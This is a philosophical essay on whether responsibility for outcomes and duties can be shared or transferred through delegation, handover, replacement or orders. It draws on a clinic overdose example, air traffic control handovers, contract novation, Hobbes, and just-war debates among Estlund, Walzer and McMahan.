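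Contributions are hard to measure. The assassin cases come from Bernstein, who shows that either case can be ranked as the one in which each assassin contributes more. If causing a death means supplying what it takes to kill, each assassin in *Two Assassins* supplied all of it, and each assassin in *Hardy Victim* supplied only part. But if causing a death means making a difference to whether it happens, the ranking is reversed, because the hardy victim would have lived if either assassin had held fire, whereas the victim in *Two Assassins* would have died even if one assassin had stayed at home. Bernstein doesn't choose between these rankings. She also finds that no leading theory of causation fits people's moral judgements. For example, a scientist who hoists a weapon onto its launch pad for testing puts far more energy into it than a politician who then sneaks in and presses the button,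 but the politician seems more responsible for the launch.

In *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs accept Proportionality and argue that a contribution is larger the closer it comes to being sufficient for the outcome. This supports Kaiserman's ranking and suggests that Ana is less responsible if her decision fell well short of ensuring the overdose. Talbert, in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (2024), argues that blameworthiness does not depend on such causal relations at all. On his view, A could deserve as much blame for shooting the hardy victim as for shooting anyone else. Similarly, if Ana deserves blame for putting an exhausted nurse on nights, she does not deserve less because the harm also required a mistake by Ben.

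Delegation also raises a problem about omissions, since a delegator's fault is often a failure to check. Bernstein describes a man, Joe, who owes $800 in rent. Two friends owe him $300 each and two owe him $500 each, but none of them pays, and he loses his home. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible, but this is hard to explain in causal terms, because Barack Obama also failed to give Joe $800, which would have saved him too. The friends presumably differ from Obama because they owed Joe the money, just as only a duty could distinguish Ana from the clinic's accountant when Ben forgot a dose.

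### Full responsibility in groups

The strongest case against Proportionality concerns people who do harm together on purpose. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, imagines ten men who agree to beat another man to death. They land equal numbers of equally hard blows, and all the blows are needed to kill him. If responsibility followed contribution, each would be responsible for the equivalent of a tenth of a death, nobody would be responsible for the killing they all intended, and they could reduce their guilt further by recruiting more friends. A short essay from Indiana University extends this to a million people who each drop one grain of sand into a pit to bury a rival. Ludwig concludes that each member of the gang is as responsible as if he had killed the man alone.

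This looks like a disagreement with Kaiserman, because each of the ten blows, like each of the two bullets in *Hardy Victim*, is necessary but not sufficient. But Kaiserman's assassins act independently, while the gang has a common plan. That might matter because, according to the essay from Indiana University, each killer counts on the others' contributions much as a lone killer counts on the mechanism of his gun, so one can treat those contributions as part of the background.

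Ana also counts on Ben, but to give the right dose. His mistake is not part of her plan, so Ludwig's argument gives no reason to treat it as background. Ludwig extends his conclusion to some harms that a group foresees without intending, but he sets aside task delegation and organisational hierarchy for lack of space. His argument is good evidence that people who pursue a harm together don't dilute their responsibility, but much weaker evidence about a delegator who wanted the task done properly.

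### Adding up the votes

One way to see whether responsibility comes in a fixed amount is to measure it and add up the results. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that depends on how close a person's action came to being decisive. If the action was a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If the action was not a cause, the degree is 0.

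Suppose nine people vote on a motion and it passes 5–4. Any of the five supporters could have defeated it by voting the other way, so *N* is 0 and each scores 1. If it passes 9–0, four supporters would have to switch sides, making the vote 5–4, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so *N* is 4 and each of the nine scores 1/5.

| Result | Other votes that must change (*N*) | Score of each supporter | Total for all supporters |
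|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 7–2 | 2 | 1/3 | about 2.3 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 9–0 | 4 | 1/5 | 1.8 |

Total responsibility isn't fixed. In a group of a given size, it falls as more people support the motion. When 2*m* + 1 people vote unanimously, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*m* + 1), so the total is (2*m* + 1)/(*m* + 1), which approaches 2 as the group grows. Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility lie between 0 and 1 but do not behave like probabilities.

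Kaiserman nevertheless accuses Chockler and Halpern of committing the pie fallacy. They motivate their measure partly by saying that responsibility is more "diffuse" after a lopsided vote. But they admit that it can also seem more diffuse after a 100–99 vote than after a 1–0 vote, although their measure gives every winning voter a score of 1 in both cases. Kaiserman infers that the feeling of diffuseness comes from the number of people responsible, which again assumes a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among them. Their measure also reverses his ranking of the assassin cases, giving each assassin 1 in *Hardy Victim* and only 1/2 in *Two Assassins*.

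The charge seems fair against that motivation but not against the measure. If four of the five votes in a 5–4 result had come from coin tosses, the one human supporter would still score 1. Her score depends on how the votes combine, not on whether anyone else is responsible, so the measure passes Kaiserman's lightning test. Halpern was then working on a revision that would have been more open to the charge, because it used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a fixed total among the members of a group according to what each adds.

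Chockler and Halpern do not claim to measure moral responsibility, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They define a separate degree of blame, the responsibility score a person should have expected her action to get, given what she knew or, in some legal settings, ought to have known. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The man with the live round scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. By this definition, Ana's blame for the overdose depends on how likely she should have thought an overdose was when she wrote the roster.

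### When the total is zero

The total responsibility for an outcome can also be zero. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and both know that Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Braham and van Hees argue in *Voids or Fragmentation* that neither friend is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing differently. They call this a responsibility void, meaning that several people's actions led to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. The example covers only what the friends did once it was too late to ask, so it leaves open whether they were careless in not settling the place beforehand.

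Voids matter more when the harm is serious and many people had a part in it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, define the problem more strictly, as arising when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible but not reasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. If someone in the group is responsible but an investigator cannot identify them, the case fits Thompson's definition but not van de Poel's.

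Some apparent responsibility voids come from accepting bad excuses. Thompson discusses the official who says that if he hadn't done it, someone else would have. If that excuse clears him, it also clears everyone who might have replaced him, so nobody is responsible. Both killers in *Two Assassins* could make the same excuse, but it wouldn't clear either of them.

Tracing removes other voids by grounding responsibility for a later event in an earlier choice, made when the person still had control. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and sank, nearly 200 people died. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but a judge threw out the cases, partly because the company communicated so badly that nobody could prove they had known of earlier incidents. Kaiserman suggests that people in such a company may be responsible because they earlier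 failed to fix its procedures. Similarly, a doctor who skips mandatory training on a dangerous drug is responsible for the harm she later does with it in ignorance. Tracing works only if someone could have foreseen, at the time of the earlier failure, what it might lead to, so some voids may remain.

Thompson thinks a problem remains even after investigators have identified everyone at fault. The damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far greater than the sum of what individuals did wrong, so full responsibility for it seems hard to assign to any set of people. This worry partly depends on there being a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, because individual responsibilities can fall short of the whole only if they were supposed to add up to it. But his proposal doesn't need this assumption. He would appoint independent, knowledgeable overseers to monitor how an organisation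 is built and correct its defects, so that people know whom to blame if the defects go uncorrected. As he notes, this deals with the problem of many hands by adding more hands. The overseers take on a new task responsibility without reducing anyone else's.

### Why some unevenness is unavoidable

Braham and van Hees proved that an organisation can design its procedures so that voids never occur, but that responsibility may then be fragmented, meaning that the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. They count someone as responsible for a feature if she contributed to it and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute.

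They illustrate this with a hiring committee. The candidates are a woman and a man who both work on social choice theory, and a man who works on econometrics. In the simplest version, three members each vote for a different candidate, and the chair's choice, the male social choice theorist, wins the tie. The member who voted for the woman is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because she helped to bring it about and could have voted for the econometrician instead. She is not responsible for the appointment of a man, because she did what she could to prevent it. The member who voted for the econometrician is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

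According to the theorem, a procedure with at least three possible outcomes must have a dictator if it never produces a void and never fragments responsibility. A dictator is a person who can bring about any of the outcomes whatever the others do. The proof begins by assuming no voids and no fragmentation, so every feature of the outcome has someone responsible for it, and anyone responsible for one feature is responsible for all of them. But a person who did her best for a losing option is not responsible for its loss, so she cannot be responsible for anything else about the outcome. Only people who backed the winning option can be responsible. The rest of the proof shows that this can hold for every combination of choices only if one person can always get her way.

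The result shows only that a void or fragmentation will occur in at least one possible course of events. It also treats every feature of an outcome as potentially relevant, even whether the successful candidate is bald, although the paper describes it as unlikely that only trivial features cause these problems.

Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids or dictators, but they think it can do harm. People can argue endlessly about whose feature mattered more. Voters can also become responsible for outcomes they hate. In the 2000 US presidential election, Floridians who voted for the left-wing candidate Ralph Nader could have voted for Al Gore. On Braham and van Hees's account, they are responsible for George W. Bush's victory there, while Gore's voters are not.

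In the clinic, fragmentation seems mostly harmless. Once Ben has discretion over the doses, Ana no longer decides every outcome alone. If the patient gets the wrong tablet on a night when nobody was available to check it, Ben may be responsible for the wrong tablet and Ana for the lack of a check. This divides what each of them is responsible for, but more responsibility for Ben need not mean less for Ana.

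### What does have to add up

Compensation is different because the payments should add up to the victim's loss, as with the patient's $30,000. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same moment and shatter a $100 bottle, which either rock alone would have broken. Suzy and Billy should not each pay $100, even though two murderers can each serve a full sentence. Kaiserman has disputed even the assumption that compensation should add up to the loss, but it is common and may help explain why it seems natural to think of responsibility as a pie.

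Suzy and Billy could pay $50 each, but under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. She then pays twice as much, although neither her throw nor her responsibility for the broken bottle has changed. Similarly, if a court divides fault into percentages and has Ana pay 30 per cent of the patient's losses and Ben 70, those figures determine what each pays but need not measure how responsible either of them is for the overdose.

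## The view that a duty can pass entirely to someone else

Kaiserman's argument that responsibility is not a pie is about responsibility for outcomes. It leaves open whether a duty about the future can pass entirely from one person to another, and the best examples for the transfer view are duties of this kind. Every day, people with demanding responsibilities hand them over and go home, and nobody thinks they are neglecting anything.

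### One controller at a time

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, which they call separation. A long flight passes through many controllers' areas, so each must hand it to the next. According to *Transfer of Control*, a reference article for aviation professionals, the US Federal Aviation Administration defines this handover as a transfer of responsibility for separation. The article adds the principle that only one air traffic control unit may control a flight at any given time. If two units were in charge, one might tell the pilot to climb and the other to descend.

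Under the FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, the first controller identifies the aircraft to her colleague in the next area before it arrives there and passes on details such as its heading. He accepts it only after checking that he is looking at the right aircraft on his screen and imposing any restrictions he needs to let it in safely. From then on, she may not change its course, height or speed without his approval. She still has to resolve any conflict with other aircraft in her own area. The FAA's *General Control* makes this a condition of transferring control, so she cannot leave him to prevent a collision by passing him one of the aircraft. International rules also require the accepting unit's consent, though two units can agree in advance that silence counts as acceptance.

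At the end of a shift, an air traffic controller hands over her whole position, including every aircraft in it. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) divided this handover into four stages. First, the incoming controller reads the status displays, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then briefs him and answers his questions. Next, he indicates that he has taken responsibility for the position, and she releases it and notes the time. Finally, she checks for anything she left out and watches in case he needs help, which she provides or summons. According to the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, the current version also directs controllers to keep the checklist displayed throughout the briefing.

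Her duties therefore end slightly after the transfer. For a few minutes she is no longer responsible for the position but still has to make sure that he can manage it. After that, she has no further duty under the procedure concerning those aircraft.

The FAA held the two controllers equally responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the briefing, and it has the same rule for its flight service specialists, whose work includes briefing pilots before take-off. According to a note in the 2014 order, the outgoing controller had to give a complete and accurate briefing, and the incoming one had to make sure that a briefing took place and satisfied him. They shared responsibility for the briefing so that responsibility for the aircraft could pass entirely to the incoming controller.

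### Debts, shifts and resignations

Contract law also allows a duty to pass entirely to someone else. Suppose Ana owes a supplier $20,000 for the clinic's drug cabinet when she sells the clinic to a colleague, Carla. If Ana and Carla merely agree that Carla will pay, the supplier can still demand the money from Ana. All three must agree to a novation to free Ana, in which the supplier releases her and accepts Carla as the new debtor. If Carla then goes bankrupt, the supplier has no claim on Ana. The supplier must consent because the value of a debt depends on who owes it, and Ana could otherwise transfer hers to someone with no money.

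Hospital staff hand over patients without asking each patient to agree. When Ben, the night nurse, finishes at eight in the morning, he tells Dev, the day nurse, what each patient has had and who needs watching. If the ten o'clock dose is missed, the failure is Dev's alone. But if Ben forgot to mention a painkiller he gave at seven and Dev gives it again, Ben is responsible for the double dose because his handover was incomplete, even though he no longer has a duty to dose anyone.

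A resignation can transfer every duty of an office to a successor, as it did when Richard Nixon resigned as US president in August 1974 and Gerald Ford replaced him. A month later, Ford pardoned Nixon for any federal crimes he might have committed as president. The pardon would have been pointless if Nixon's liability for those crimes had passed to Ford along with the duties.

A transfer can reasonably be considered complete if any duties the earlier holder still has about the task are ones she would have had even if she had never held it. Requiring her to have no duties at all would be too strict, because anyone who sees a light aircraft come down in a field should phone for help, including a retired air traffic controller.

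### Who has which job

In *Apportioning responsibilities* (1987), the political philosopher Robert Goodin explains why such transfers matter by contrasting two reasons for holding someone responsible. On the usual model, people do it to place blame, so they look for bad intentions or carelessness. On Goodin's model, they do it to assign tasks, so the difference between "my job" and "your job" becomes central. Blame still has a place, because assigning tasks would be senseless if nobody had to account for how they performed them.

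Goodin imagines a terrorist gang that hides a bomb in some rubbish at the back of a busy shop. The mastermind is most responsible for the deaths, followed by the person who set the bomb off, the person who planted it, the store detective, who searched carelessly that morning, and the janitor, who had not cleared the rubbish the night before. Goodin argues that intentions cannot explain such a fine ranking, since everyone in the gang intended the same deaths and intending does not come in degrees. The comparison between the detective and the janitor matters most for the transfer view. Neither wanted anyone to die, and either might have prevented the explosion, but looking for danger was the detective's job. If they had swapped jobs the day before, they would presumably have swapped places in the ranking.

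In another of Goodin's cases, a mother who has custody of her child after a bitter divorce neglects it, and it dies. She is the most responsible, but the father is substantially responsible too, because he could have prevented the death by using the visiting rights a court had awarded him. The health visitor who should have called is less responsible than the father, but still substantially so, and neighbours and grandparents who might have noticed have some responsibility. Goodin clearly does not think that giving one person a task frees everybody else. But the father's responsibility seems to depend on the visits he could have made. If another family had adopted the child and he had lost all his parental rights, he would have had no visiting rights to use.

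Moving a duty also changes who will deserve blame later. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson, 2014) deals with obligations that make anyone who has them and does not fulfil them blameworthy. If the duty to give the ten o'clock dose has passed from Ben to Dev, then Dev is the one who will be blameworthy if he neglects it. No blame has moved, because nobody has done anything wrong yet. People can therefore arrange in advance who will be blameworthy if a duty is neglected, although on Kaiserman's view they cannot transfer the blame afterwards.

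The philosopher Henry Richardson, in *Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility* (1999), gives reasons to think that institutions can move moral duties as well as job descriptions. He discusses responsibilities to look out for certain concerns over some future period. For example, he had said that he would be responsible for watching his nieces while they swam, and neglecting this would have been a moral fault. Nobody could have written out everything the job required, such as how deep was too deep or when to call the girls in. Richardson thinks that most moral rules likewise hold only in general, so someone has to make them more specific as cases arise.

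Richardson looks for a middle position in which institutions divide up the authority to interpret and revise moral rules. If nobody could adapt a rule, people would have to follow it even when it led to disaster, but if everybody could adapt it whenever that seemed best, nobody could rely on it. On his view, an office-holder can change the working rules through which a community tries to follow moral truth, but she cannot change moral truth itself, which he thinks not even God has the authority to do. Williams (2006), in *Infrastructures of responsibility*, similarly objects to political theory that treats most institutions as little more than a practical convenience.

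Institutions also determine who may change how responsibilities are divided. Richardson's example is the conflict between parents' control of their children's religious upbringing and the public's interest in raising just citizens. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Richardson thinks the court has a pivotal role in the "second-order division of responsibility" on such questions, although ordinary people's opinions also have some influence. A transfer view based on institutions is stronger than one based on private agreements. Ana cannot lose a duty just by agreeing with Ben that it is his, because the law and the clinic's rules determine which duties she can transfer and how.

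Richardson's account also suggests why the earlier holder has to lose something. Ana and Carla cannot both have the last word on staffing, so when it goes to Carla, Ana can no longer have a duty to decide. She could still have a duty to watch and to warn, since neither requires the last word.

### When a transfer is complete

Suppose Ana retires on 1 May and Carla takes over the clinic. Carla has accepted the post, is competent to do the job, and has the authority and resources it requires. The people to whom Ana owed her duties have agreed to the change, and Ana has kept no power to intervene. In June, Carla understaffs the night shift, and a patient gets the wrong dose. Ana has not failed in any duty. Removing the conditions one at a time shows how much her release from duty depends on each.

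The duty may not pass to Carla unless she accepts it. If Ana posts her the keys with a note while Carla is on holiday, and Carla never opens it, Ana has abandoned the clinic. But the new holder does not always have to agree to each new duty. A hospital can often move a nurse to another ward whether or not she likes it, because she took a job in which this could happen. The earlier holder may have no say either. Under one arrangement in the FAA's rules, military authorities take responsibility for keeping their own aircraft apart, and controllers can neither invoke the arrangement nor refuse it. The controllers remain responsible for separating those aircraft from certain others that are not taking part.

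It is less obvious that the person who takes on a duty must be competent. Suppose Carla forged her qualifications. Björnsson holds that people can be obligated to do only what they are able to do, so if she could not run a clinic at all, the duty could not have become hers. But most incompetent managers can do something. Carla could hire a deputy, close the ward or admit the truth, so it seems more accurate to say that she has the duty and is failing in it. If Ana chose her without looking at the certificates, Ana is responsible for making a bad choice in April, but it does not follow that Ana still has a duty to run the clinic in June.

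Authority and resources matter more directly. If Ana keeps control of the budget and refuses to pay for a second night nurse, Carla cannot have a duty to hire one, and at least that part of the duty to staff the ward safely is still Ana's. The FAA matches duties to powers in a similar way. In a point out, a controller gets a colleague's approval for an aircraft to enter his area while she keeps radio contact with the pilot. Under FAA rules, he must keep that aircraft apart from his own traffic, but she normally remains responsible for handing it on later. A controller can even lose a duty for a few minutes. Once a pilot starts to follow a collision-avoidance instruction to climb or descend, the FAA no longer holds the controller responsible for separating that aircraft from others. She must not contradict the manoeuvre, though she still has to give warnings, and her responsibility resumes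 when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude.

How much consent matters depends on the duty. The clinic's owners appointed Ana, and if she sends Carla in her place without asking them, they can still expect Ana at work on Monday. But the clinic usually owes patients proper care from whoever is on duty. A change of staff could harm them, but the usual protection is to check that the new person is competent, not to ask every patient for consent. Airline passengers are in the same position and seldom know when one air traffic controller replaces another. If Ana promised a frightened patient that she would sit with him before his operation, however, only he can release her from that promise, no matter how kind her substitute is.

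The last condition is that Ana keeps no power to intervene that comes from a role, such as a right to give Carla orders. Suppose she stays on as an adviser who can overrule Carla. If she learns that nights are short of staff and does nothing, she has failed to use a power she holds for such problems. Merely being able to intervene does not show that a transfer was incomplete. A visitor who sees Carla about to inject the wrong drug can and should shout, but he has never been responsible for the clinic. Similarly, the FAA requires any controller who knows that an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground or to another aircraft to raise the alarm, without assuming that whoever is responsible for it has noticed. This duty applies equally to a controller who has just passed the aircraft on and to one who has never handled it, so it is not left over from an earlier responsibility.

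### What stays behind

A defender of the retention view can accept all this and reply that only a future duty has moved. Ana is still responsible for what she did as head of the clinic, which fits Lenk's distinction between task and moral responsibility. The defender can add that people who hand over a task usually keep the duties to choose the right person, to supervise, and to step in when things go wrong. Ana has all three towards Ben.

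The point about the record is correct, and Nixon's pardon illustrates it. The three duties are common but not universal. Consider a controller who retires after her last shift. Her managers chose her successor, and she has neither the authority to supervise him nor a radio with which to step in. If he makes a mistake the following week that has nothing to do with how she handed over, she has breached no duty. One such case refutes the claim that task responsibility can never pass completely from one person to another.

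The defender might say that she is not quite free. Suppose she remembers at home that she forgot to mention a faulty radio. She should certainly ring the tower, and a stranger would have no such duty. But she has to ring because she left the radio out of the briefing, and she would have had no reason to call if she had mentioned it. Her duty is to repair her own mistake, and she could have that duty even if she no longer had any duty to look after the aircraft.

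A subtler objection is that no duty passes, because the old controller's duty ends and a separate one begins for her successor. Lawyers often describe novation as ending one contract and making another. But a successor usually takes over existing commitments. A controller who accepts an aircraft, for instance, must normally comply with the restrictions that the previous controller issued. In any case, the dispute is about whether the first person is still bound. If she isn't, and someone else is bound in her place because of the handover, that is enough to support the transfer view, whether or not the same duty has moved.

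### Delegation or replacement?

A better defence of the retention view is that the retired controller never delegated anything. Her replacement answers to the same managers she did, whereas a delegate works under the delegator, who keeps her place. Ben is Ana's delegate at night, but Dev replaces Ben in the morning, and Carla replaces Ana when she retires. If Carla agrees to pay Ana's debt and the supplier does not release Ana, Ana has delegated the payment. In a novation, Carla replaces her as the debtor. The international rules for air traffic make a similar distinction. The unit responsible for controlling all the aircraft in a block of airspace may "delegate" control of some of them to another unit, but the rules use "transfer" for moving the responsibility itself to the next unit.

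A weakness of this defence is that if delegating means keeping a place that carries a duty of oversight, a delegator keeps some task responsibility by definition. This doesn't settle whether Ana could free herself by changing the arrangement. The useful question is which powers she keeps, and the arrangement's label is a poor guide to them. Ana might sign a document that gives Ben "sole responsibility" for nights but still set his hours, read his charts and be able to dismiss him. She would still be delegating the work, despite the document's wording. Conversely, a founder who keeps the title of president but has no powers has in effect been replaced.

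Some arrangements fall between the two. Suppose Ana remains head of the clinic but hires an agency to run the night shift for five years, and gives up any right to supervise it, interfere or take it back during that time. Even if the law allowed such a contract to end her duties to the patients, which for some duties it does not, she would still have chosen the agency and chosen to give up the right to interfere. If it was foreseeable that someone would need to step in, tracing makes her responsible for being unable to. She can lose the duty to supervise and still be responsible for having given it up carelessly.

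Even in an ordinary delegation, one duty can be described as passing completely. Before Ben arrived, Ana had to give the night doses herself. Now Ben has to give them and Ana has to oversee him, so she seems to have lost one duty and acquired another. A retention theorist can say instead that Ana has had the same duty all along. Goodin's analysis supports this reading because it treats a responsibility as a requirement to see to it that something happens. A man responsible for feeding his dogs has done what he should if he has seen to it that they are fed, even if someone else fills the bowls. In the same way, Ana's duty was always to see to it that patients got the right dose, and she now does so through Ben.

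The two descriptions of Ana's duty lead to different conclusions if she supervises Ben faultlessly and he still gives 50 mg. She has completely fulfilled a duty to oversee him with care, but not a duty to see to it that the patient got 5 mg. Goodin allows that people can discharge a responsibility more or less fully, depending on how close the result is to the one required, but ten times the right dose is not close.

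## The view that authority moves responsibility to those who give the orders

A duty can pass from one person to another before anything has gone wrong, as when one air traffic controller replaces another. Some defenders of the transfer view go further and claim that an act can belong to the person who ordered it and not to the person who did it. Suppose Ana tells Ben to give a patient 50 mg of a drug, Ben asks whether she means 5, and she insists on 50. Ana is responsible for the overdose on both the retention view and this version of the transfer view. On the retention view, Ben may be responsible too, but on this version of the transfer view he is not, because he acted on Ana's authority.

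### Hobbes's actors and authors

Thomas Hobbes gave the claim its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. He took his terms from the theatre. An "actor" speaks or acts for someone else, as an attorney does for a client, and the "author" is the person who owns the actor's words and actions, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor has it when the holder of that right has commissioned him.

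This view works well for contracts. If an attorney signs an agreement within the authority his client gave him, it binds her as if she had signed it herself. If he exceeds that authority, she owes nothing, and if he only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds him instead.

Hobbes then extends the idea to wrongdoing. An author may command an actor to break the law of nature, Hobbes's name for the basic rules of morality. If an earlier covenant obliges the actor to obey, and he does, Hobbes concludes that "not he but the author" has broken the law. The actor would have broken it by refusing, since it forbids people to break their covenants.

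The extension is much less convincing. People can take on contractual obligations for one another, but a soldier and his commander can't settle between themselves whether the soldier killed someone. Hobbes also assumes that a promise to obey still binds when the command is to do wrong. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, imagines that you promise to turn on a friend's irrigation system, then realise that flipping the switch will electrocute the woman next door. The promise gave you a duty, but a stronger duty overrides it. If you had known about the danger when you promised, you would never have had the first duty.

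Hobbes's scheme does not reliably move responsibility to those who give the orders, either. He holds that when many people give one representative unlimited authority, each of them owns everything the representative does, and he explains the power of kings in this way. A soldier who kills on the king's orders therefore acts on the king's authority, but the king also acts on the soldier's authority, so the soldier shares ownership of the order he obeys.

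### The night before Agincourt

In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, a common soldier expresses this view. On the night before Agincourt, the disguised king tells three of his soldiers that the king's cause is just. "That's more than we know," says Michael Williams. John Bates replies that they needn't know, because if the cause is wrong, "our obedience to the King wipes the crime of it out of us".

Williams adds that in that case the king will have "a heavy reckoning to make". He imagines the legs, arms and heads chopped off in battle joining together on Judgement Day to accuse him. Williams's claim is compatible with Bates's but doesn't follow from it. The king could have to answer for starting an unjust war even if the soldiers had to answer for fighting in it.

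Henry answers with two comparisons. If a father sends his son to sea with merchandise and the son dies in a state of sin, nobody blames the father for the son's damnation. Nor does anybody blame a master for the damnation of a servant whom robbers kill while he is carrying the master's money. Henry adds that some of the soldiers are already murderers or thieves, and that the king did not make them so. "Every subject's duty is the King's," he says, "but every subject's soul is his own." Williams accepts that a man who dies in sin has only himself to blame.

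But Henry has changed the subject. Bates was talking about the crime of fighting an unjust war, and Henry answers by talking about sins the soldiers committed on their own account. The father and the master in his comparisons also gave innocent orders. Henry doesn't discuss a master who sends his servant out to rob people, which would be a closer parallel.

### Permission, excuse and transfer

Bates's line is attractive partly because it could mean three different things. Suppose a general orders a gunner to shell a farmhouse.

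| What the order might do | What this means for the gunner | What happens to the general's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Permit the act | Firing was not wrong for him | Nothing |
| Excuse the gunner | Firing was wrong, but he deserves less blame or none | Nothing |
| Transfer responsibility | The general now has responsibility that would have been the gunner's | It grows by whatever the gunner loses |

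People often assume, without noticing, that when someone has permission or an excuse for an act, responsibility for it passes to someone else. If the gunner is not to blame, they think, his share of the blame must have gone to the general.

When a subordinate is excused for following an order, his blame need not have moved to the person who gave it. Suppose a general knows that only families are sheltering in a farmhouse, but tells a gunner that it is an ammunition store and orders him to fire on it. In one version, the gunner believes him and fires. In another, the gunner has seen the children through his binoculars and fires anyway. Only the deceived gunner has an excuse. If excusing him moved his blame to the general, the general would be less to blame in the version where the gunner knew about the children. That is hard to believe, because the general gave the same order and told the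 same lie in both versions.

Kaiserman uses a trolley case to make the same point about permission. B acts permissibly when he saves ten people by diverting the trolley towards V, but he is still responsible for V's death, even though A set the trolley going to make him divert it. A created B's reasons for acting, much as a commander does by giving an order that soldiers have a duty to obey. Kaiserman allows that A may be more responsible than B, because A intended the death and B only accepted it as a side effect. But A can be more responsible without any responsibility passing from one to the other.

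A defender of authority might say that a soldier may be entitled to leave the judgement to the person giving the order, because it is that person's job to decide. B, by contrast, had to judge for himself whether to divert the runaway trolley.

### Estlund's honest mistakes

The philosopher David Estlund has developed this reply most fully. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), he considers orders that come from a legitimate authority and respect the rules for fighting. A soldier would have to obey such orders if the war were just, and Estlund asks whether the soldier must also obey them if it is unjust. He assumes that the soldiers volunteered.

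Estlund starts with a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best, but they convicted a man Jason knows is innocent. Jason could let the man escape a 20-year sentence without anyone realising he had done it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason may keep him in jail, and in fact must. For readers who doubt this, he gives the case of a guilty embezzler who took $1,000 and also got 20 years, when any sentence over five years was indefensible. If Jason may hold the embezzler for the full term, an act can wrong its victim without being wrong for the person who carries it out.

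The order has this effect because of the process behind it. Estlund imagines replacing the trial with a vote in which citizens choose whom to lock up for whatever reasons they like. Everyone has one vote, including the defendant, so the procedure is fair in a way, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty. Jason could not justify jailing anyone by pointing to the result, even someone who happened to be guilty. An order binds him only if it comes from an honest and competent effort to get the answer right. Estlund calls this requirement the honest mistake standard.

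Estlund next considers an executioner who knows that the condemned prisoner is innocent. He assumes for the sake of argument that death would be a just punishment for the guilty, and sees no clear reason why her duty should differ from Jason's. In war, the counterpart of a jury trial is a democratic process with free and adversarial public debate, which tends to take the country to war only when war is just. If that process makes an honest mistake, the soldier should not replace its verdict with his own. Estlund stresses that these conditions are demanding and that declarations of war have often failed to meet them. Severe limits on debate, official deception, or a great imbalance of power in favour of people eager for war would all be grounds for doubt.

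Even a good process has authority only within a limited "range of error". An order loses its authority if it is far from what would be just on the facts as the authorities state them, or if their view of the facts is far from reasonable. Giving prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three may fall within the range, but torturing them does not. Estlund applies this to the 2003 US invasion of Iraq, assuming that the American system met his standard and that the war was just only if Iraq was a serious threat. A soldier who had good reason to think Iraq was no threat should still have obeyed if the government's mistake was not too unreasonable. If the government's claims were utterly irrational or dishonest, the soldier might have been free, or even bound, to refuse.

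The same limits apply in a clinic. If a pharmacist checks every unusual prescription, Ben may have to give a dose he thinks slightly too high, once he has raised his doubts and the pharmacist has confirmed the dose. But an order for ten times the right dose is clearly wrong, and he may not obey it even if Ana insists.

Estlund's argument, if it succeeds, establishes a permission to obey and sometimes a duty to do so. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) describes each death as a wrong, but not one committed by the obedient soldier. The state was already wrong to order the killing, and the soldier's obedience doesn't add his responsibility to the state's, so no responsibility is transferred. The soldier can leave to others the task of deciding whether the war is just, but he must still ask whether anyone is doing that task properly.

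### Walzer's soldiers and McMahan's objections

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) takes a more lenient view of soldiers, holding them responsible for how they fight but not for whether their country should be fighting. Estlund quotes Walzer on the soldier who commits atrocities: "The atrocities are his own; the war is not." Walzer therefore exonerates even Erwin Rommel, a general who fought for Hitler but evidently kept to the rules of war.

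Walzer appeals partly to the pressure on soldiers and partly to the value of loyalty to one's country. Estlund thinks neither is enough. If soldiers are free enough to answer for shooting prisoners, it is hard to see why pressure should excuse all of them for joining the war. Loyalty also seems a poor reason to fight for a government that makes no effort to act justly. In *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, Kutz (2025) describes a more practical defence of treating both sides' soldiers alike. If an army punished captured enemies merely for fighting, enemy soldiers would have less reason to fight by the rules. This is a good argument about liability, but it leaves open whether those soldiers did wrong by fighting.

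Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who carry out an unjust attack usually act wrongly, even under orders. The soldiers who resist them have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and the attackers' government can't take that right away by issuing an order. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria put it more bluntly in a passage that Estlund quotes: "one may not lawfully kill an innocent man on any authority".

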